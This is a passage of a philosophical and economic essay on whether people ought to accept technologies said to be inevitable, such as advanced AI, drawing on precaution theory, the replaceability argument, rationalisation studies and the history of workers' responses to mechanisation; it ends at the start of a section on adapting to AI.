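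Whether advanced AI meets the second condition depends on who is deciding. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country may be content with life as it is, but a patient with a fatal disease is not, because the minimum that caution guarantees is an early death. Gardiner's principle therefore supports delay for some people but not for others. Bostrom similarly argues, on different grounds, that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

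Cautious people can also disagree about which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that a chemical might save, though the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst result of treating the lake is −17, if it dies anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But if the chemical would have worked, doing nothing gives −12 instead of −5, a regret of 7. The regret from treating the lake is at most 5, so a rule that minimises the greatest regret favours treatment. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and Hansson's example is some evidence for that.

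### Learning about harm in time

Delay is more useful if people learn something while they wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described why this is difficult, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

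The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives nuclear reactors as an example of entrenchment. Reactors cooled by heavy water at first cost less to run than those cooled by ordinary water, and were probably safer. But developers chose ordinary water for nuclear submarines, and private companies then did the same for power stations. By the time safety became a major public concern, ordinary-water reactors were far ahead. Entrenchment isn't always permanent, though. Governments eventually removed lead from petrol and ozone-destroying gases from refrigerators.

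Gans's model also gives a way to measure how little a small trial may reveal. Suppose people think there is a probability μ that a technology is harmful, and that their chance of noticing any harm equals the share I of the economy that uses it. If they notice none, the probability falls to:

μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + 1 − μ]

If μ, the probability that the technology is harmful, starts at 50%, it falls only to 47% after a tenth of the economy uses the technology without visible harm. If half the economy uses it without visible harm, the probability falls to 33%. It reaches zero only with universal use, and by then everyone has been exposed to any harm.

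A well-designed trial can detect harm much more effectively, because researchers look for it instead of waiting to notice it. That is why drug companies can learn a lot from a few thousand volunteers. The best kind of delay therefore lets researchers build and test a technology on a small scale while keeping it out of general use. Even small-scale testing would be too risky for a technology that could cause a catastrophe in the laboratory. Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies that people can still correct cheaply after they discover a mistake.

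### Changing the order of arrival

Governments and funders could try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, rather than slow all research. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twelve. Delaying both by five years would leave the two-year gap unchanged, but delaying the danger by one year and speeding up the defence by one year would close it. As one way to slow AI, Grace suggests moving money and researchers from large, poorly understood systems to work on understanding them.

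This approach avoids some of the harm of a general delay, since useful research can continue. But many technologies both protect and endanger people. A tool that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. AI is especially hard to classify, because it may be the source of one danger and the best defence against several others. Funders also have to judge which technologies are protective before they know how people will use them, so they still face the Collingridge dilemma.

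### How a delay can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a government stopped companies from training larger models but let research on chips and methods continue, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. The computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has been estimated to halve every eight months. At that rate, an eightfold gain in efficiency would accumulate during a two-year pause.

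This is a reason to end a pause gradually, perhaps by allowing three doublings four months apart. It isn't a strong reason to avoid pausing, because the leap after a pause would probably take developers no further than they would have gone without one. Research would also slow down if companies couldn't test their ideas on new models or earn money from them. The main drawback is that people would have less time to get used to each stage.

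A delay could also make careless developers more likely to build the technology first. Suppose that five of the ten actors in the first example are careful, with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if they build it first, and five are careless, with a 20% risk. If each of the ten has a 5% chance a year of building it, the average wait is 2.5 years and the average risk is 15%. If the careful actors drop out, the wait rises to 4.4 years, but the risk rises to 20%. Dropping out therefore makes the world safer only if people can use the extra two years to cut the careless actors' risk by more than five percentage points. A rule that binds all ten actors avoids this problem, so whether such a rule can be enforced matters a great deal in arguments about a race.

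Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, because officials might decide to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. This fear is reasonable, and an expiry date or clear conditions for ending the pause would reduce the danger. But someone who holds the inevitability thesis can't consistently share the fear, because if opposition can at most delay a technology, a pause can't prevent it for good. Bostrom is consistent, since he thinks competition would probably end the delays unless a single actor or international body had control.

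### Bans, taxes and liability

Governments can also discourage a harmful technology by making people pay for the damage. Gans compares this with prohibition in a model of two rival technologies, A and B. Scientists choose which to improve, and firms choose which to use. After a first round of use, A turns out to be harmful, while B may or may not be.

A numerical example shows how the policies differ. Suppose each successful improvement adds 10 to A's benefit, and its harm is 15. After one improvement, using A does a net harm of 5. After two, it does a net good of 5. Gans compares four policies:

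- **A ban on research into A** is the worst. Firms go on using the harmful version, and nobody can improve it.
- **A ban on using A** stops the harm, but it also removes the reason to develop a version that would be worth having.
- **A tax equal to A's harm** does at least as well as a ban on use. It drives out the first version but lets firms adopt the improved one.
- **Liability for harm that actually occurs** does at least as well as the tax. It also makes firms and scientists allow for the possibility that B is harmful.

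The model is good evidence against banning research while leaving a harmful product on sale. It provides much less evidence about delaying a technology before anyone knows whether it is harmful, because Gans compares the policies only after use has revealed A's harm. He adds that if laboratory research could reveal harm in advance, there would be more reason to do that research before using the technology.

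The ranking also depends on the size of the harm. If A's harm were 25, even the improved version would do more harm than good, and Gans agrees that this strengthens the case for a ban. Another weakness of liability is that firms can't pay more than they have. A company that might earn billions from a launch, but could lose only its assets if the launch killed millions, would still have too much reason to go ahead. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed everyone. To prevent harm on that scale, a government has to act before the launch, by requiring tests and safeguards or imposing a delay.

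## Does it follow that we should accept what cannot be stopped?

Suppose somebody will build a technology whatever its opponents do. The best case for accepting it starts from a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought implies can", which means nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A bystander who can't swim does no wrong by failing to reach a drowning child. Likewise, if people can't prevent a technology, they have no duty to prevent it.

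Stoic philosophy also seems to support accepting what cannot be stopped. Epictetus, a Stoic who taught in the first and second centuries AD, told his students to put their effort into what is up to them, such as their judgements and aims, and to stop worrying about what isn't, such as their property and reputation. Campaigners have limited time, and pursuing a hopeless ban leaves less of it for working on safety rules or helping workers who lose their jobs.

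The principle and the advice are both sound, but they don't justify everything people mean by acceptance. The bystander who can't swim still has to call for help. A doctor who can't save a dying patient can still relieve the pain, and must not hasten the death just because it is coming anyway. So people who have no duty to prevent a technology may still have a duty to delay it, make it safer or stay out of it. "Ought implies can" also excuses people only from what is impossible. If a campaign has a 2% chance of averting a disaster, success is unlikely but possible, and whether people ought to try depends on what they would have to give up and how bad the disaster would be.

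The Stoic advice is even less useful as an excuse for taking part. An engineer can't control what rival companies do, but she can decide whether to work for one of them. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything. But according to Aulus Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, he also thought nobody should listen to wrongdoers who take refuge in fate as if in a shrine.

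### The idle argument

Ancient critics thought that anyone who believed in fate should stop making any effort. Cicero gives their argument in *de Fato*. If you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. Philosophers called this the idle argument, because people who followed it would do nothing all their lives.

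In reply, Chrysippus distinguished two kinds of fated event. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and the wrestler Milo can't be fated to compete at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called these outcomes "co-fated" because they are fated only together with the acts that bring them about. A patient may likewise be fated to call a doctor and to recover as a result.

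The idle argument goes wrong in the words "whether or not", because a patient who will in fact recover might have died without treatment. The same mistake is easy to make about technology, which, unlike an eclipse, arrives only if people build it. A forecast that AI will replace most workers is therefore partly a forecast of what investors, engineers and voters will decide. Even if the forecast is correct, their decisions still matter, because it will come true only through them. If good safety laws arrive with the technology, that will probably be because somebody campaigned for them.

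Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, did not think Chrysippus had solved the problem. He argued that if earlier causes determine everything, they also determine whether the patient calls the doctor, so nothing is in the patient's power. Since he thought some things are obviously in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. A strict technological determinist could accept that earlier causes leave nothing in our power, and say that engineers are bound to build the machine and protesters are bound to lose. But that wouldn't give anyone a reason to accept the technology, because advice to accept it and advice to resist it would both be fated, and either might influence the people who heard it.

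Chrysippus's reply applies to builders as a group, but a single engineer can often truthfully say that a technology will arrive even without her help, because others are ready to take her place. Her argument is much better than the idle argument and needs a separate answer.

### Is something right because it is coming?

Some people move from expecting a future to approving of it, as when they urge others to get on the right side of history. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper called the view that what is coming is right because it is coming "moral futurism". He saw it as a version of "might is right" that sides with whoever will be mighty later. But people can expect something and still think it bad. In the summer of 1940, a sensible person in France could have expected Germany to win the war. Germany lost, but collaborating with the Nazis would have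 been no better if it had won.

A milder version of moral futurism is more reasonable. Later generations may know more than we do, so if we could tell that they would approve of something, their approval would be some evidence in its favour. But it would be evidence because of what they knew, not because the thing had arrived. They might also approve only because they had never known anything else. Barnett and colleagues don't need either version. They write that "we should be glad" of full automation only after arguing that it would bring cures and abundance.

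Popper also denied that anyone could predict the general course of history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that what people know affects what they do, and that nobody can predict what people will know in the future, because anyone who could would know it already. He also distinguished trends from laws. Astronomers can predict the movements of the planets far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas a social trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. The rapid fall in the computation needed to train a language model, for example, would stop if nobody paid for the research.

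Popper's argument about knowledge proves less than he thought. People can often predict that somebody will make a discovery without knowing what the discovery will be. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its leaders planned to have the sequence of human DNA within fifteen years, and they finished in thirteen. A forecast that somebody will build a certain machine can be reasonable in the same way. Popper's argument is stronger against Barnett and colleagues' broader claim that the future course of civilisation is already fixed. That course depends on what people learn about a technology's dangers and how to control them, and nobody knows yet what they will learn.

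Popper noticed that people who believe in historical laws seldom behave as if effort were pointless. Many of them want to speed history up or, as Marx put it, to "lessen the birth pangs" of the new society. Popper thought this was inconsistent, which is a little unfair, because someone can believe that an outcome is certain but its date is not, and work to bring it forward. His more important warning here is that such believers are dangerous, because they come to see any suffering on the way as necessary and expect the benefits at the end to outweigh it. Even if a technology is bound to arrive, it doesn't follow that every harm on the way is bound to happen too.

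### Blame for an inevitable event

In his lecture *Historical Inevitability*, published in 1954, Isaiah Berlin argued that if vast impersonal forces really determined history and everyone's actions, praising or blaming anybody would make no sense. He thought many people found the idea of such forces attractive because it gave them what he called a moral alibi. He also quoted the American judge Louis Brandeis's remark that "the irresistible is often only that which is not resisted".

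The Marxist historian Isaac Deutscher (1955), in *Determinists All*, agreed that people misuse inevitability in this way, as the old German Social Democrats did. But he objected that Berlin had confused determinism with fatalism. Determinists think that everything has causes, including human effort, and they can be extremely active, as the communists of the time were. He also pointed out that a theory can be true even if people use it as an alibi. Both objections are right. A reviewer in The Spectator (1955) objected that Berlin wanted historians to make moral judgements but rejected the idea that the world has a purpose, which might have given them a standard. That is a problem for Berlin's moral philosophy, but people can agree that a particular act was wrong without agreeing on the purpose of human life.

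The dispute over determinism matters less for technology than it seems to, because an outcome can be almost certain even if nobody is forced to bring it about. Suppose a hundred scientists could each build a dangerous device, and each independently has a 5% chance of deciding to. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so an observer could reasonably call the device inevitable. Yet every scientist is free to refuse, and nearly all of them will, so whoever builds it can't claim to have had no choice.

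### Believing and adapting

Accepting a technology can mean believing that it will come, and this is the kind of acceptance a forecast most directly supports. Even then, people should believe it only as firmly as the evidence allows. Someone who puts the chance at 90% should still think about what to do if the technology doesn't come.

A forecast also supports adapting, but adapting rarely requires inevitability. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion if the technology arrived. It is worth paying for, on average, if the chance of arrival is above 20%. So even people who expect a ban to succeed may be wise to prepare for its failure. Nor does preparing oblige them to stop opposing the technology, any more than fitting a smoke alarm obliges a family to stop trying to prevent fires. (Whether acceptance makes people feel better or cope better is a question for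 psychologists.)

The forecast also leaves open who should adapt. People usually tell workers to adapt, who must then retrain, move house or take lower pay. But the owners of the machines could also adapt, by paying higher taxes or introducing the machines more slowly. If automation is worth as much as its supporters think, the owners could compensate the workers and still profit.

### Protest that will fail

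A forecast that a technology cannot be stopped gives people reason to drop their opposition only if stopping it permanently is all they could achieve. Opponents can usually also win time, safer designs or compensation. British campaigners did not get rid of textile mills, but they won a law in 1833 that kept children under nine out of most of them, and another in 1847 that limited women and teenagers to ten hours' work a day.

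Even a protest that wins no concession may influence what other people do later. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, describes what he called spirals. A party that loses votes looks hopeless, so more voters leave it. One more vote for a losing party may therefore do some good by slowing its decline, even though it won't change the result. Glover also thought that people who act independently help others feel less pressure to conform. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did nothing to stop the atomic bomb. But he went on to help found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

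Other reasons for protest don't depend on its effects. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued in 1979 that people can have good reason to denounce an injustice they can't prevent, because doing so dissociates them from it. Epictetus admired the Roman senator Helvidius Priscus for something similar. When the emperor Vespasian told Priscus to stay away from the Senate, Priscus answered that he had to attend as long as he was a senator. Asked what good one man had done by this, Epictetus replied that Priscus had stood out, like the purple stripe on a toga, and set an example. Epictetus evidently didn't think his advice about what is up to us meant that people should keep quiet.

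These reasons have limits. A protester who cares only about avoiding complicity may neglect people whom a compromise would have helped. Organizers who promise victory without expecting it are deceiving their supporters. But people who protest honestly and can bear the consequences aren't irrational just because they expect to lose.

### "Somebody else would have done it"

The replaceability argument is the claim that taking part in a harmful project does no harm because someone else would do the same work. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. He was probably right about much of it. Several researchers independently found versions of backpropagation, the method for training neural networks, and a Swiss laboratory was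 winning image-recognition contests with similar networks in 2011, a year before Hinton's students had their famous success. But few people worked on neural networks during the decades they were out of fashion, so the field might well have developed more slowly without him.

Politicians use the same argument to defend arms exports. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair warning in 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry, another country would supply the arms. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* calls this the inconsequence argument, and replies that selling weapons to an oppressive regime can wrong the regime's victims through what the sale expresses, even if the regime would have got the weapons elsewhere.

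Glover described a scientist considering a job developing chemical weapons, whose excuse is that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observed that most people don't take this excuse very seriously, but that it is hard to reject if one judges acts by their consequences. He accepted that an act that truly makes no difference does no wrong, but he thought people claim far too often that their acts make no difference. A donor who can't end a famine may still save one person, which is not a negligible difference.

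People also overlook harms that are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who come upon a hundred villagers, each with a lunch of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. Suppose instead that every bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet all 10,000 beans are gone and the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. Many engineers on a large project are like these bandits. Each makes the project go slightly faster, so they aren't mere replacements for one another.

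Bernard Williams used a similar case in 1973 to argue that consequences aren't all that matters morally. George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical weapons, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a much keener rival will take it and advance the research further. Anyone who counts only consequences has to say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, since he would spend his working life on something he deeply opposed merely because of what somebody else would do.

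The best defence of the replaceability argument is William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines Sophie, who takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. If she hadn't taken the job, somebody else would have produced at least as much carbon dioxide and probably given away much less. Her choice makes some people better off and nobody worse off. MacAskill grants that George has a reason to refuse, but argues that many people have no such deep commitment against the jobs open to them. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews.

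MacAskill doesn't extend his argument to hit men or concentration camp guards, although both may be easy to replace. So replaceability can't excuse a job by itself, because it also matters what kind of act the job involves.

### When the replacement is incomplete

How much difference a worker makes depends on what would happen without her. Suppose a company will launch a harmful product in two years if a certain engineer joins. The product will injure 1,000 people a year until a safeguard arrives five years from now, or 3,000 people in all.

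| If she refuses | Injuries | Effect of her joining |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good engineer starts the same day | 3,000 | None |
| A replacement launches the product three months later | 2,750 | 250 more injuries |
| Nobody suitable applies, and the launch is a year late | 2,000 | 1,000 more injuries |
| A careless replacement launches on time, with 1,200 injuries a year | 3,600 | 600 fewer injuries |

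The replaceability argument succeeds completely in the first row. In the last row, she even has a reason to take the job, as George did. But she can seldom be sure which row applies to her. If all four were equally likely, her joining would cause about 160 extra injuries on average, which is far fewer than 3,000 but still a serious harm.

Economics gives a rough way to estimate how fully other people replace a worker who refuses a type of job. Her refusal raises pay slightly, which attracts some new workers and leads employers to cut some posts. Let d be the percentage by which employers cut posts when pay rises by 1%, and s the percentage by which the supply of workers grows. Total employment in that job then falls by d/(d + s) of a worker. If d and s are equal, it falls by half a worker. If supply responds nine times as strongly as demand, it falls by only a tenth of a worker. So "someone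 else would do it" is a better excuse for people with common skills than for those with rare ones. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each, which suggests it thought they would be hard to replace.

Replaceability also reduces the credit for doing good. MacAskill's Sophie could have worked as a doctor for a charity and saved ten lives a week, but if her replacement would have saved nine, taking the job would have saved only one more. Likewise, if somebody else would soon build the same AI training environments as Mechanize, the company can take credit only for bringing the promised cures forward by the time its rivals would have needed to catch up. An engineer who accepts the inevitability argument therefore has less reason to join the company, as well as less reason to feel guilty about joining.

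Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. But their engineers have other options, such as testing the systems for faults or campaigning for a law that binds every company. Even if something is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people should hasten it. Everyone dies eventually, but it is still wrong to murder someone or to kill them by driving carelessly.

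### Staying to do it better

Some people join a dangerous project because they think they will be more careful than whoever would take their place. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines British politicians' claim that arming Saudi Arabia can be permissible, or even laudable, for this reason. Anthropic has defended its own existence with much the same argument, saying that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

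This argument can succeed only if the careful developer stays more careful than its rivals and doesn't speed up the race by joining it. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, a careful company will gradually become like the rival it was meant to improve on. Its staff may not notice, because people are good at finding reasons to continue work they enjoy. Yoshua Bengio (2026) admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he did this for years and assumed others would solve the problem before it was too late.

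Bengio asks researchers who put safety first to leave. The risk is that less careful people will replace them, as in the last row of the table. But replacing a researcher does not necessarily undo the effect of a public resignation. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, some important staff who remained there endorsed the warning publicly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, though calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to it.

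Whether to leave or stay depends on the researcher. One who can block an unsafe launch may do more good inside a company, while one whose objections are ignored is mostly helping it build the technology faster. Benton expects the companies to keep building it, but he left to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe their systems are.

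## Does acceptance make the transition easier?

People who reject the moral case for acceptance may still find a practical case persuasive. A campaign that is bound to lose uses up money and goodwill and may end in violence. If workers, firms and governments agreed early that a machine was coming, they could plan for it and spend the money on retraining and income support.

This argument owes a lot to William Ogburn, who had helped compile the list of multiple discoveries. In *Social Change* (1922) he introduced the term "cultural lag" for his idea that machines usually change first, laws and customs take years or decades to catch up, and people suffer in the meantime. One of his examples was industrial accidents. By the late nineteenth century many workers were getting hurt in American factories and on the railways, but to get compensation they usually had to sue their employer and prove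 negligence. The states began to pass lasting compensation laws only around 1911. The guidebook to the 1933 world's fair in Chicago had a much cruder version of the idea as its motto, "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms".

Ogburn's own example doesn't fit the motto. Compensation laws made industry conform too, because employers who had to pay for injuries had a reason to make their machines safer. The laws also followed years of campaigning and lawsuits. Germany, which had much the same machines, had introduced accident insurance in 1884, so the length of the lag depended on politics.

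### How people feel once a change arrives

Psychologists have found some evidence that people come to accept what they can't avoid. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, argued that events seem more desirable as they come to seem more likely. This is a form of rationalisation, which means seeing a state of affairs as better because it already exists or is expected to.

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested whether people rationalise an expected change more once it takes effect. The first field study examined San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban began and 50 others the following week, and the second group viewed it more favourably. With so few people, this is weak evidence.

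In the second study, 248 smokers in Ontario reported how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would soon forbid it. Laurin asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and the other 121 two days after. The first group gave much the same answer. The second group said they had smoked less in those places than they had originally reported. This study measured what smokers remembered, not whether they approved of the ban.

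The third study followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him as to become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the shift also appeared among people who had learned nothing new about him, and Pacific Standard reports it among those who disliked his performance at the inauguration. Pleasant surprises about Trump therefore probably don't fully explain the shift.

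In all three studies, people already knew that the change was coming. They may have warmed to it a little while they waited, but they came to view it more favorably when it took effect. Laurin concluded that polls taken in advance overestimate how much opposition a policy will face, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. That is useful to a government deciding whether to go ahead, but it gives opponents no reason to give up beforehand, since they would feel better afterwards anyway.

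An earlier pair of experiments tested how certain a change has to be before people accept it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the change was certain liked it more than those who had read only about the experts, and students who thought it was likely liked it less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

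In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those who read that the ban was certain in the United States said they cared less about using a phone at the wheel than those who read that it was certain in India. When the ban was only likely, those who read about the United States said they cared more. It made no difference whether the ban was "very likely" or "somewhat likely".

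These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to calm people with a forecast, because an honest forecaster can rarely promise more than "very likely", and in these experiments that provoked resistance. But the groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and some differences were only marginally significant. The results also fit poorly with the earlier claim that people find an outcome more desirable as it becomes more likely, unless they respond differently when they are about to lose a freedom. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) reports that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy if nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or if they were too mentally busy to think about it, so their acceptance did not come from judging the policy to be good.

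None of these experiments measured whether people were better off. Feeling better is worth something, but rationalisation can hide a loss. If workers misremember how much they used to earn or enjoy, as the smokers misremembered where they smoked, they may ask for less compensation than they are owed. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise a very sudden or abhorrent change, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages. For many people, losing a livelihood would be more like such a change than like a ban on bottled water.

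### Why some workers accepted machines

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how differently English textile workers responded to two kinds of machine. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, it took 300 hours with the best machines. Spinners rioted in 1779 but did not try again to stop spinning machinery. Cheap yarn had created a boom in weaving, which was easy to learn and could be done at home, and many former spinners took it up.

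The handloom weavers had no such boom to move into. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, as factories began to adopt power looms. The looms can't explain the whole fall, because by the usual estimates Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, compared with some 240,000 handloom weavers. War had also disrupted trade, and too many people had taken up weaving during the good years. In 1808 the weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, which would have helped them through the change without banning any machines, but Parliament refused.

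The Luddites also wanted more than to stop machines. The movement began in 1811 among stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire, who broke frames that their trade had used in some form for two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods and cut pay. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked new machines that threatened to replace them. The House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the stocking trade in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death that year, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. The finishers lost their trade anyway, so their campaign is a good example of the losing fight that supporters of acceptance have in mind.

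In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) count more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities during the Swing riots of 1830–32. Farm labourers had earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain with hand tools. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes where Caprettini and Voth found evidence of these machines, and in 13.6% of the others.

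Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate it. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, although they had been no more riotous before 1830. They estimated that one extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, though the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The estimate is too high to take literally. Old newspapers and surveys mention only a fraction of the machines, so each recorded machine probably represents several unrecorded ones.

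The effect of the machines also depended on what other work labourers could find. In the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. Caprettini and Voth call this result tentative, but it is consistent with the case of the spinners, who also stopped protesting when they could find other work.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues more generally in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that workers tend to welcome machines that make their skills more useful and resist machines that replace those skills, unless they can see good jobs elsewhere. Rulers before the industrial revolution often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared unrest. Mid-twentieth-century American workers mostly accepted machines because wages were rising and other employers were hiring. His distinction can be hard to apply in advance, since the spinning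 machines replaced spinners but made weavers more valuable. Still, the history supports his account, in which an easy transition produces acceptance, which is the reverse of the practical case.

### Who loses when the change goes well

The replacement of American telephone operators was about as smooth as supporters of acceptance could hope for. In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T installed dial telephones across more than half of its network, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used census records to follow what happened to the operators and to the young women who came after them.

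When a city changed to dial telephones, the number of young operators fell by 50–80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators there and were over 25 at the time of the change were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators elsewhere. Among operators of all ages who still worked, about 10% had moved to lower-paid occupations because of the change.

Younger women who entered the job market afterwards seem to have escaped this harm. The change removed operating jobs for about 0.7% of young women, but the share of young women in work stayed about the same. More of them became restaurant workers or secretaries, often in businesses that had not employed secretaries before. The estimate is not quite precise enough to rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operating jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found signs that the adjustment went worse in cities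 where the Depression had left few jobs.

So a local economy can recover even though many of the people who lost their jobs do not. An average across the two groups would hide the older operators' losses, and the people who most need help may be few enough for politicians to ignore.

Employers who believe a forecast can plan early, which can help existing workers. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, an employer who stops hiring five years before a machine arrives will have only about a third of the original staff left to dismiss. But the people the employer would otherwise have hired have to find work elsewhere.

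### New work or bargaining power?

Mechanisation eventually made British workers much richer, but the gains took decades to reach them. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. A weaver who lost his income in 1815 was unlikely to live long enough to benefit much.

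Acemoglu and Johnson explain how output can rise without wages rising too. Employers base pay on how much one more worker would add, and a machine can lower that amount even as it raises average output per worker. Suppose ten weavers each make 10 metres of cloth a day. The owner then buys power looms that let four workers make 200 metres, so output per worker rises from 10 metres to 50. But if a fifth worker would add only 5 metres because every loom is already staffed, another worker is worth half as much to the owner as before.

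Wages can recover if cheaper goods create enough work in related trades, as happened with weaving after 1780, or if people find new tasks that machines can't do. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that neither is enough unless workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively.

The timing only partly supports their argument. Wages began to catch up around the middle of the century, when few workers could vote and unions had little legal protection. Railways and other new industries were hiring by then, which probably explains much of the early improvement. Power may explain more about working conditions, since the factory laws of 1833 and 1847 shortened hours when employers had shown little wish to do so themselves.

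Historians generally think that the Swing riots kept threshing machines off many farms for years, which protected winter work but also kept farming less productive. The abstract of an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas, though the published abstract leaves this out. The riots also helped to bring about political reform, but farm labourers gained little from it. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher.

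### Adapting without giving up the fight

Opposition is often the reason somebody pays for adaptation. Imagine a port where new cranes would save the owners £10 million a year and cost the dockers £4 million a year in wages. If the dockers can delay the cranes for a year, the owners would gain by paying them any amount less than £10 million to avoid the delay. The dockers can therefore win compensation even if everyone knows the cranes will come eventually. If they promise from the start not to resist, the owners have no financial reason to pay them.

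In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast agreed to let employers introduce labour-saving methods it had long restricted. In return, employers promised not to lay off fully registered workers, and paid about $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The deal did much less for casual workers, who had less power to cause delays.

This kind of bargaining has limits. A group that can block a machine may demand far more than it will lose, and the delay hurts customers. Workers who are easy to replace can't bargain this way, so they depend on governments.

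Government help can work, but its benefits are limited. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme that retrains people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, which let him compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. Congress let the programme close to new applicants in 2022. Policies that help workers adapt need political support too, and workers who have stopped making demands are unlikely to provide it.

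### Adapting to AI

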